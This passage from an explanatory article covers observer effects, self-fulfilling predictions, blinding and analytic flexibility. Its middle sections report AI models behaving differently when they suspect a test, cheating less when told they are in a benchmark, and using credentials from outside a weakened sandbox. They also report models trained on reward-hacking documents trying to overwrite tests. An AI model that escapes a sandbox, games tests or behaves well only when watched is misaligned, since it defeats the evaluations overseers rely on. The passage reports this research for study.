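| Paediatricians prescribing antibiotics for viral illness | 46% | 17% |
| Swedish adults voting, with an interview after or before the election | 93% | 95% |
| Obstetricians estimating a baby's weight to within 10% | 67.9% | 68.5% |

One plausible explanation is that doctors can decide to use hand rub but cannot simply decide to estimate weights better, but this does not explain every result. In another study, general practitioners who reviewed cases with researchers prescribed antibiotics for cellulitis, a skin infection, in 42% of cases, the same rate as practitioners who had no such review. The largest differences also come from weaker study designs. For example, the two hand-rub figures are ten months apart, and the observers used different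 procedures each time.

McCambridge and colleagues estimated that about 93% of the variation among the fourteen results reflected differences between the studies rather than chance. They concluded that there is "no single Hawthorne effect" and proposed studying "research participation effects" instead. For instance, a questionnaire about cancer screening may prompt someone to think about screening for the first time, even if they do not care what the researchers want.

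Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) pooled 15 newer studies in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* and found a larger odds ratio of 1.41. But the ratio was 1.04 in the eight better-quality studies and 1.79 in the seven weaker ones, so poor design may account for much of the apparent effect. Their definition of the effect also includes selection bias, which arises because people who agree to join a study differ from those who refuse. Selection bias is worth measuring separately because making the observer less visible wouldn't reduce it.

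The effect of being studied is often small but occasionally large. It varies too much for a standard correction, so investigators have to estimate it for the behaviour and setting they are studying.

### Comparing the remedies

Using unobtrusive records is the obvious way to avoid disturbing people. The Swedish researchers checked official voting records, so they didn't have to ask people whether they had voted. Records can also reveal an effect that an experiment misses. Berkhout and colleagues ran a trial of flu-vaccination posters in French waiting rooms. Vaccination rose by about 3% both in practices with the posters and in those without, while it fell by 2.4% across the district. The trial could still compare the two groups fairly because both were taking part, but taking part may have raised vaccination rates in both.

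But people sometimes change the records too. When paramedics learned from a memo that researchers would study their paperwork, they began recording patients' medications and allergies more often. A rise in recorded allergies would have been poor evidence that more patients had them. Records that people keep for another purpose are safer if those people don't know a researcher will read them, but not telling them can raise questions about consent.

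When an observer stays for a long time, people have time to return to their normal behaviour. In one study of outpatient clinics, patients reported 13% better care when researchers began watching the clinicians, but their reports returned to the earlier level after 10 to 15 consultations. Discarding the first 15 consultations would have avoided most of the problem. The right number will differ in other settings, and researchers can look for it by plotting the results against time since the observer arrived. Waiting will not help if the results never settle, or if they settle at a level that the observer is still affecting.

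Studying people repeatedly can even increase the effect. Schoolchildren who answered smoking questionnaires every year for five years reported somewhat different habits from those who answered only the last one. The two groups came from different schools, which may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always get used to being studied.

Varying how visible the observer is lets investigators measure the effect of being watched. In one intensive care unit, clinicians secretly recorded hand hygiene during two periods and announced that they were watching during two others. Compliance was 47% in one secret period and 55% in the announced period paired with it, and 48% and 56% in the other pair. Because the difference appeared twice, a gradual improvement in hygiene is unlikely to explain it.

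Researchers can also replace an observer with a camera. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, combined nine studies and estimated that 15% of participants changed their behaviour because of a camera. This figure relies on participants' own reports, and people may not notice changes in their own behaviour. Herath and colleagues suggest hiding a study's hypothesis from participants, but that may not be enough. The paediatricians in the table thought the researchers were studying communication and still appeared to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics.

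If suitable records exist, they are usually the best choice. Otherwise it makes sense to vary the observer's visibility for a small part of the study, use the difference in behavior to estimate the effect of being observed, and give people time to get used to the observer before collecting the rest of the data.

### Labels and forecasts that people act on

None of these remedies deals with a reaction to the published results. *Systems thinking, complexity and the philosophy of science* discusses the systems theorist Geoffrey Vickers's contrast between observations of the solar system and observations of people, which can feed back and change what the observer is studying. The article rejects a sharp line between natural and human systems, partly because people also construct their observations of natural systems in different ways. Still, a published forecast can change what people do in a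 way that it can't change an eclipse. For example, an economist's forecast of a shortage can lead people to buy enough to empty the shops.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is failing. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank cannot turn its loans into cash quickly enough to pay them. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the failed bank as proof. Merton also recognised that a prediction can prevent itself from coming true.

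One of Merton's real examples suggests checking whether a description still holds where people have stopped acting on it. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left these workers with few other ways into many industries, so some did take strikers' jobs. Both sides could agree on the number of Black strikebreakers and still disagree about the cause. Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers.

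Sometimes people learn how experts classify them and change their behaviour or their view of themselves, and the experts then have to revise the classification to fit. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995). One of his major examples was multiple personality disorder. When the diagnosis became more common in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17. By then, clinicians and patients saw having many personalities as part of the disorder.

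The rising average does not prove a loop, because clinicians who expected more personalities may have reported more, an expectancy effect. Comparing places that adopted the diagnosis at different times would give better evidence. Looping would be a more convincing explanation if symptoms in each place changed only after patients there had heard about the disorder, even when the clinicians assessing them did not know they had heard about it.

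### When an accurate forecast has changed the outcome

A forecaster who keeps revising a prediction can end up with one that is both accurate and a cause of the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) explains mathematically how this happens. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

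Standard methods of prediction assume that the data come from a fixed probability distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the prediction itself. If θ stands for the published model or forecast, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes it produces, and ℓ for the penalty for error, then the expected penalty is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where the outcome z comes from D(θ)

The forecast θ affects this penalty in two ways. The forecaster compares θ with the outcome, and θ is also one of the causes of that outcome.

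Suppose publicity about large crowds attracts more people to a market, so that the average number of visitors, in thousands, is 10 plus half the published forecast. A forecaster starts by predicting 10 and then publishes each new average as the next forecast.

| Published forecast | Average outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |
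| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error halves each time, and the forecasts approach 20. At 20 the forecast is accurate, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. To the forecaster, this looks like learning about a market that always draws about 20,000 people. Without a forecast, though, only 10,000 would come. The original forecast of 10 was correct for the market without a forecast, and became wrong only because the forecaster published it.

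Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast such as 20 performatively stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces. They prove that repeated updating reaches a stable point if the outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast. With squared error and a straight-line response like this one, each extra unit in the forecast must move the average outcome by less than one unit. If it moved the outcome by 1.5 units, the errors would grow with each update. If the outcome were 30 minus the forecast, forecasts starting at 10 would alternate between 10 and 20 forever.

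An unstable forecast can have a lower expected penalty than a stable one. Suppose attendance also becomes less predictable as the forecast rises, with a variance equal to the forecast. The expected squared error of a forecast f is then f + (10 − f/2)². This is 20 for the stable forecast of 20, but 19 for a forecast of 18, even though average attendance would then be 19. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore publish 18, which draws a smaller but more predictable crowd. Rewarding accuracy can thus give forecasters a reason to steer the system.

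A forecast's accuracy doesn't show how much it affects attendance. A forecast of 20 would also be correct if the market always drew 20,000 people whatever anyone published, or if attendance simply matched the forecast. To distinguish these possibilities, the forecaster has to vary the published number. With several similar markets, the forecaster could publish 12 for some and 16 for others, choosing at random. Average attendance would be 16 and 18, so raising the forecast by four raises attendance by two. Extending the line back to a forecast of zero gives an attendance of 10.

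Another check is to write down a forecast and keep it sealed until after the event. In this example, a sealed forecast of 20 would be 10 too high. Real responses may be delayed or uneven, and people may react to other forecasts, so one sealed forecast gives only a rough idea of the effect.

### AI models that suspect a test

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also react to observation. Developers test a model in staged situations to predict how it will behave in ordinary use. These predictions are less reliable if the model can distinguish the tests from ordinary use.

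Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same model, of which Fable has the stronger safeguards against misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both versions stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how the models would behave in real-world settings.

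One of its tests placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a program can reach. Most of the more than 1,800 tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The new model may well be more restrained, but it may also be better at recognising when it is being tested, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributes to the drop.

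Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model, includes a measure of how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an online forum post by cheema (2026), reports that 43% of the conversations with Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

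The post argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. The direction matters because a model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or take more risks in the belief that nobody could get hurt. The 43% figure applies to audits, so it does not measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that varied whether the prompt told the model it was being tested. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

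This is direct evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change what it does. It comes from one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most revealing change to a prompt from an earlier post, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The true effect of observation could be larger than the gap between 34% and 7%, because the model may have suspected a test even without the added line. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, so its low rate of cheating on obvious traps may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

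Developers cannot solve the problem by discarding the conversations in which a model mentions a test, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which used three extreme scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained that the model often said it thought the scenarios were tests, and that it expected the model had often suspected this without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

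The remedies used with human subjects don't all work equally well with AI models. Long acquaintance is unlikely to help with a model that starts each test with no memory of the previous one. Records of real use are more promising, and Anthropic already reviews transcripts from inside the company. But such records contain few examples of the rare, dangerous situations that developers often most want to know about. To study those situations, developers can run the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test, and report how much the model's behaviour changes.

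### Writing about AI as training data

Language models learn from text that includes articles, stories and research about AI, so a description of how AI systems behave can become training data for later systems. If those systems learn to behave as described, the description could be self-fulfilling.

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as its designers intended. The researchers used language models to help write two sets of artificial documents, one saying that Claude tends to reward hack and the other saying that it does not. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour. Models trained on the first set became somewhat more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked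 their code. Further training of the kind developers use to produce a helpful assistant removed the most serious behaviour, but some subtler effects remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about aligned AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

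These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the descriptions and then measured what the models did. They are weaker evidence of how much existing writing has affected the models people use, because Tice and colleagues deliberately increased the share of particular documents and used models that are small by current standards. The effects persisted after later training, which is a reason for concern, but developers of leading models train them more extensively than most experiments can reproduce.

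Developers could estimate the effect of a real body of writing by training otherwise identical models with and without it, although this would be expensive for a large model. A simpler precaution is for researchers who publish descriptions of AI behaviour to state exactly which model they studied and when. If a later model behaves the same way, they should check whether their description was in its training data before treating the result as confirmation.

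## Finding out whether expectations changed the result

Like a published description, an investigator's unpublished expectation can change a system. An expectancy effect is a change in recorded or produced results caused by what the investigator expects. It can arise while the investigator handles a subject, writes down what happened or analyses the data. Researchers can test for it at any of these stages by varying what the investigator knows or expects, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results.

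### Clever Hans and the labelled rats

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, showed crowds a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, tell the time and read. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and a commission that included a circus manager found no sign of a trick.

In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes varying what the questioner knew. In one test, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answers. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner.

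Pfungst then worked out how the answers reached the horse. Hans started tapping when questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed and their heads rose slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst later took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while other people thought of a number. Nearly all of the 25 people he tested made similar movements, mostly without realising it.

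The commission had looked for deliberate signals, and there were none. Watching Hans answer many more questions would not have helped either, as long as the questioner knew the answers.

Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, created an expectation on purpose. They gave each of 12 psychology students five ordinary rats. They told half the students that their rats came from a strain bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs were bred to be bad at them. The researchers had assigned these labels at random. Each rat ran a simple T-shaped maze ten times a day for five days, and earned food if it chose the darker arm.

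The "bright" rats averaged 2.3 correct runs a day and the "dull" ones 1.5. The "dull" rats also refused to leave the start on 29% of runs, compared with 11% for the "bright" rats. Students who thought their rats were bright described them as more pleasant and said they handled them more gently.

The students both handled the rats and scored them, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap came from real differences in the rats' behaviour. The refusals suggest that some of it did, because a rat that stays put is hard to misrecord. A second scorer who did not know the labels could have corrected biased scoring, but not the effects of rough handling. To prevent both, the researchers would have had to keep the labels from the students. The experiment was also small. Although it used 60 rats, the expectations being tested were the students', and there were only 12 students.

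### How much blinding changes a result

Medical researchers have measured more precisely how expectations affect scoring. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected clinical trials in which one group of assessors knew which treatment each patient had received, and a second group judged the same outcome without knowing. Because both groups judged the same trial, differences in patients or drugs cannot explain their disagreements.

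*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, compares unblinded with blinded assessors on outcomes that call for judgment. For yes-or-no outcomes, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If half of untreated patients do badly and blinded assessors find that treatment cuts this to 44%, unblinded assessors with the average bias would report a cut to about 34%. For outcomes on a scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40).

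The same review found almost no effect of blinding in four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, with a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13). An assessor's hopes can affect a rating of how depressed a patient seems much more easily than a count of deaths, so an average over both kinds of outcome is a poor measure of the effect on either. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between blinded and unblinded trials, which may differ in other ways.

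The problem extends beyond medicine. In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) searched published papers and found that blind methods were uncommon, and that studies without them tended to report larger effects and more significant results. The lack of blinding may not explain the whole difference, because researchers who skip it may also be careless in other ways. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, which concerns research on animal behaviour, cites more direct evidence from several psychology studies, in which two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. Careless but unbiased observers would make errors in both directions about equally often. According to the article, bias should be greatest when the variable is vague, the subject is hard to see, the observation requires judgment and the observer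 has a stake in the answer. Researchers who study how a swarm or an organisation behaves often face all four conditions.

Blinding is often only partly possible, because a surgeon knows which operation she performed and a patient knows whether he has been talking to a therapist. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) found that 59% of 258 large trials in four leading medical journals left at least some of the patients, carers or other staff unblinded. This matters when patients report their own results. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, Hróbjartsson's group found that patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effects by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for assessors, though some of that may be a real change in how the patients felt.

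*Reporting animal research*, which explains a widely used set of guidelines, asks researchers to say who knew which group each animal was in at four stages: allocating the animals, running the experiment, assessing the outcome and analysing the data. It points out that researchers who can't blind every stage can always blind some of them. For instance, someone who did not perform the surgery can score the recovery. Blinding can fail without anyone noticing, as when a side effect reveals who got the drug. Researchers can check for this by asking assessors to guess each subject's group and comparing their accuracy with chance, although assessors may guess correctly because the treatment plainly works.

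### One question, one dataset and 71 teams

Even if data are collected blind, the analyst may know what answer they want. The analyst has to decide which cases to drop, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use. If there is no real effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Different analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance is lower, but trying several and reporting the best one still makes a false positive more likely. People also tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them, so errors that produce the expected answer are more likely to go unnoticed.

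Researchers can examine these decisions with a many-analyst study, in which several analysts separately answer one question from the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked teams of researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The data came from an international survey in which people said whether the government should provide things like health care, housing and jobs. Each team first reproduced an earlier study, which had found no effect of immigration, and then extended it as they thought best.

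The 71 teams with usable results produced 1,253 estimates. Each one gives the change in the probability that a person supports the programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates clustered around zero but varied depending on who did the analysis. A tenth of them were decreases of more than 7.1 percentage points, and a tenth were increases of more than 5.2.

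Some of this spread comes from teams answering different questions. Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because they could choose between two measures of immigration and six measures of support. Immigration might reduce support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points hold. Researchers publishing a paper on "immigration and welfare support" would have to make the same choices, and few readers would notice that the researchers behind another paper with a similar title had measured something else.

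### An adjustment that can hide an effect

Before the teams saw the data, each researcher had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation in results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and disagreed. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, size, statistical skill and experience of the topic, they found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams' (standard error 0.031).

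The earlier analysis had adjusted for the statistical methods each team used, and Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect of the teams' politics. Suppose method A always gives an estimate of 0.04 and method B always gives −0.04. Eight of ten pro-immigration teams choose A, and eight of ten anti-immigration teams choose B. The pro-immigration average is then 0.024 and the anti-immigration average is −0.024. But teams that used the same method all got the same estimate, whatever their politics. A regression that adjusts for method compares teams with others that used the same method, so its estimate of the effect of politics is zero, even though politics led the teams to different methods.

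This argument is sound, because adjusting for a step through which a cause works removes the part of the effect that passes through that step. Researchers who want to know whether politics affected the results should not adjust for the choice of method, but should study it separately as a possible route for that influence.

Borjas and Breznau did study it separately. They picked out five choices:

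- whether to combine the questions about different programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration as the share of foreign-born residents or as yearly net migration
- whether to use a model that allows for grouping by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination and assigned each team the average for the combinations it had used. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams in these assigned averages was 0.058, or 68% of the original gap of 0.085. With a different measure of a team's politics, the share was 54%.

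These percentages may be too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. When only one team uses a combination, the average for that combination is the team's own average. The calculation then attributes everything unusual about that team's results to the five choices, including the effects of choices that are not on the list. A better test would run all 58 combinations on the data while holding every other choice fixed.

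### An association that appears only after adjustment

The raw averages differed by much less than the headline figure. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, so the pro- and anti-immigration averages were 0.033 apart. The groups differed more at the extremes. Large, statistically significant negative estimates made up 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' results and 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'.

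Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) puts the gap at 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03, when every team counts equally. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Most of the rise to 0.085 comes from adjusting for the teams' disciplines.

An adjustment can legitimately uncover a hidden association. Here is an invented example with ten teams on each side:

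| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociologists | 8 teams, average 0 | 2 teams, average −0.06 |
| Economists | 2 teams, average 0.10 | 8 teams, average 0.04 |
| All teams | average 0.02 | average 0.02 |

Within each discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.06 higher, but the overall averages are equal, an effect statisticians call suppression. It happens here because most pro-immigration teams are sociologists, and sociologists in this example get lower estimates for some other reason.

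Suppression requires the discipline with more pro-immigration researchers to be the one whose usual methods give lower estimates. A researcher who relies on suppression should explain why these would go together, and ideally predict it before looking at the data. Otherwise it is easy to try adjustments until one produces an association. Borjas and Breznau adjust for discipline because disciplines differ in their methods and training may shape people's politics. This justifies the adjustment but does not explain why it should widen the gap. People's politics could also affect which discipline they enter, in which case adjusting for discipline would hide part of the effect, just as adjusting for method does.

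### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates, from four teams, that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Auspurg and Brüderl report that correcting the coding makes the effect statistically insignificant. They add that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 paper, and that using the 2022 approach also makes the effect indistinguishable from zero.

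The four teams were in the dataset but had no influence on the result. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes the critique at length, each of these teams was alone in its discipline category. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams with others in the same category. If only one team has a psychologist leading two economists, for example, there is no other team to compare it with. The regression sets that category's average to the team's own average, which leaves no difference for the team's politics to explain.

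In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false". They add that the critique contains no new evidence requiring a correction, and that their article had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and of data collected for another purpose.

They have a good case that "error" is the wrong word, since their supplement describes the discipline categories and the regression seems to have used them. But the critics' main point applies even if there was no error. A defensible choice that stops four teams from counting is still a problem if the result depends on it. With only nine anti-immigration teams in the sample, a few teams can change the answer.

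The supplement contains some evidence for Borjas and Breznau's side. When they used only the lead author's discipline, which gives a handful of broad categories, the gap was 0.068 with a standard error of 0.028. Broad categories should leave fewer teams alone in a category, so the effect may not depend entirely on the four teams. Their other check found a gap of 0.080, but it doesn't answer the objection because it used 28 categories for 71 teams, which makes lone teams more likely.

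The complaint about the outcome and the weights is weaker evidence that Borjas and Breznau made an error. A later paper does not have to copy an earlier one, and they had a sensible reason to give each team equal weight, since politics varies between teams and some teams submitted many more estimates than others. The complaint is still evidence that the result is fragile, because the 2022 choices were also reasonable and Breznau had helped make them.

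Both sides also ran many alternative analyses. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred analysis and two close variants of it. The two sides got opposite results from the same data because they disagreed about which analyses were reasonable enough to include. The 883 analyses also share data and many choices, so they are far from independent of one another.

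Some of the argument is about significance thresholds. In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the original article stars results with p below 0.10 and that a table in the reply stars those with p below 0.20. Readers answered that 0.10 is customary in economics, but none defended 0.20. Gelman thinks the data are noisy and that the researchers should say so. He adds that even an estimate one standard error from zero is some evidence about direction, as long as nobody selected it for being favourable, which the two sides dispute.

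In a preprint version of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) suggest that their critics may be the biased ones. They say that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. This could be a sign of bias, but people who check others' work tend to pick studies they already doubt. Either way, it is irrelevant to whether the four teams were left out.

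Borjas and Breznau are right that the 2022 analysis could not have detected an effect working through the choice of methods, but they have not established that there was one. The unadjusted gap is in the direction they claim but is imprecise, and the larger adjusted gap depends on choices that other competent researchers would make differently. It is also not obvious which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want. One reader of the blog post mentioned libertarians who favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

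The researchers had also stated whether they expected immigration to reduce support. These expectations were almost unrelated to their views on immigration laws (a correlation of −0.08) and had no significant effect on their estimates.

### AI analysts with assigned attitudes

Nobody can assign political views to researchers at random, which is why it is so hard to separate the effect of politics from that of discipline. Researchers can, however, assign attitudes to AI systems. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave language models a dataset, a hypothesis and a quantity to estimate, and left them to write and run their own analyses. They used four models and three questions:

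- whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin
- whether programmers take longer over their tasks when they have AI assistance
- whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

Each analyst received one of five instructions. The first just described the task. The second added that the hypothesis was plausible, and the third that it was implausible. The fourth asked the analyst to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged it to search for a significant result. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected runs with invented results or serious errors of method. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

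Analysts with the same data and question often reached opposite conclusions. The share supporting the hypothesis was higher under the strongest confirmation-seeking instruction than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming question. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, which fits the finding that the human teams' expectations hardly predicted their estimates.

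The experimenters assigned the instructions, so the instructions must have caused the differences. This is much better evidence of cause than the immigration data provide, but it concerns the effect of instructions, not of an analyst's own preferences. Language models are trained to follow instructions, including an instruction to hunt for a significant result. A human analyst with a preference may hunt less, or may do it without realising. The experiment fits the situation of someone who asks an AI system to "find evidence that" something is true. That person may get what they asked for in a report that looks like any other.

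The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instruction and about 22% of those with a neutral, sceptical or positive one. Among the runs that passed, the differences between instructions were smaller but did not disappear. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, so it may have missed some of the same problems the analysts did. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by such instructions or carry them out more skilfully.

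### Choosing a safeguard for each stage

Three methods can limit the effect of expectations, and each works at a different stage.

| Method | Stage it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Handling subjects and recording outcomes | The researcher measures the wrong thing, or chooses an analysis to suit |
| Preregistration | Choosing the main analysis | The plan is biased from the start, or too vague to bind anyone |
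| Many defensible analyses | Reporting the result | The data are biased, or someone picks the set of analyses to suit |

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for the analysis before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because of the answer it gives. If Borjas and Breznau had registered their discipline categories in advance, nobody could suspect them of picking those categories to get their result, but the four teams would still have had no influence on that result.

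A plan can also contain its author's preconceptions. The immigration teams registered 79 model specifications in all, and their results still varied widely. Many of their plans also left out details that the teams had to settle while working with the data. A useful plan includes rules for awkward cases, such as missing answers or a category with only one member.

Researchers can test how much a result depends on choices that could reasonably have been different by running many defensible analyses, often called a multiverse analysis. Five yes-or-no choices give 32 analyses, which a computer can run in minutes. If the estimate stays between 0.03 and 0.05 in all of them, the choices hardly matter. If it ranges from −0.07 to 0.05, readers need to know that, whichever analysis the researcher prefers. Reporting which choices change the estimate most also helps, because those are the choices worth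 debating.

AI analysts make it easier to repeat an analysis many times. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team that had studied the red-card question, and let them fill in whatever the team had left unstated. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the unstated details had made little difference. But AI analysts also make it easier for a dishonest researcher to run a thousand analyses and publish only one, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts along with their data and code.

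None of these methods replaces another. A thousand analyses of the scores from Rosenthal and Fode's maze would still show that the "bright" rats did better, because the bias was already in the scores. Blinding the students would have prevented that bias, but would not have stopped an analyst from dropping inconvenient rats. If a study depends on somebody's judgment of what a subject did, blinding should come first, since no later analysis can recover what an unbiased observer would have seen. If the researchers have already explored the data, it is too late to blind the collection and preregistration offers little protection, so a multiverse analysis is usually the best option left.

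Analysts can also blind themselves. A colleague shuffles the labels that matter, such as which teams are pro-immigration, and the analyst makes every analysis choice on the shuffled data before seeing the real labels. The analyst can still notice that four teams have no influence, but can't tell whether including them would strengthen or weaken the support for the hypothesis. Borjas, Breznau and their critics have all seen the results, so they can no longer do this with the 71 teams. But they could agree now on the discipline categories, the outcome and the weights for the next many-analyst study that asks its researchers about their politics.

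## Comparing raters and reading agreement scores

People who know nothing about a study's hypothesis can still apply the same label in different ways. Suppose a rail company wants to know how many of its emails are complaints. One reader counts "Why was the 8.15 late again?" as a complaint, and another counts it as a question. Blinding would not help, because neither reader is hoping for a particular result. The company can gauge the problem by measuring inter-rater agreement, the extent to which people who judge the same items separately reach the same answers.

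### How to run the comparison

The order of the steps matters:

1. Define the categories. An email might count as a complaint if the writer reports a problem and holds the company responsible for it.
2. Write a codebook, a set of rules with examples. Borderline cases are the most useful part, because nobody needs help with an email headed "Formal complaint". The codebook might say that asking why a train was late is a question unless the writer also wants an apology or a refund.
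3. Train the raters on practice emails that will not be in the study, and revise the codebook where they get stuck.
4. Have the raters judge the real emails separately, each in a different random order.
5. Compute agreement before the raters discuss anything. Afterwards they will agree on nearly everything, but only because they have talked until they did.
6. Study the disagreements. If the raters then change the codebook, they should test it on new emails.

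*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), which scores AI models built for satellite images and other geographic data, used 20 models for a trial run. When rating the support that came with each model, the raters disagreed twice about how to distinguish a detailed README file from a separate documentation website. A sentence in a codebook can settle that kind of disagreement.

A rater's standards can change after training. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* warns that raters may become stricter, more lenient or tired as a study goes on. Mixing a few early items back in near the end is an easy way to check for this.

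### Two inboxes with 80% agreement

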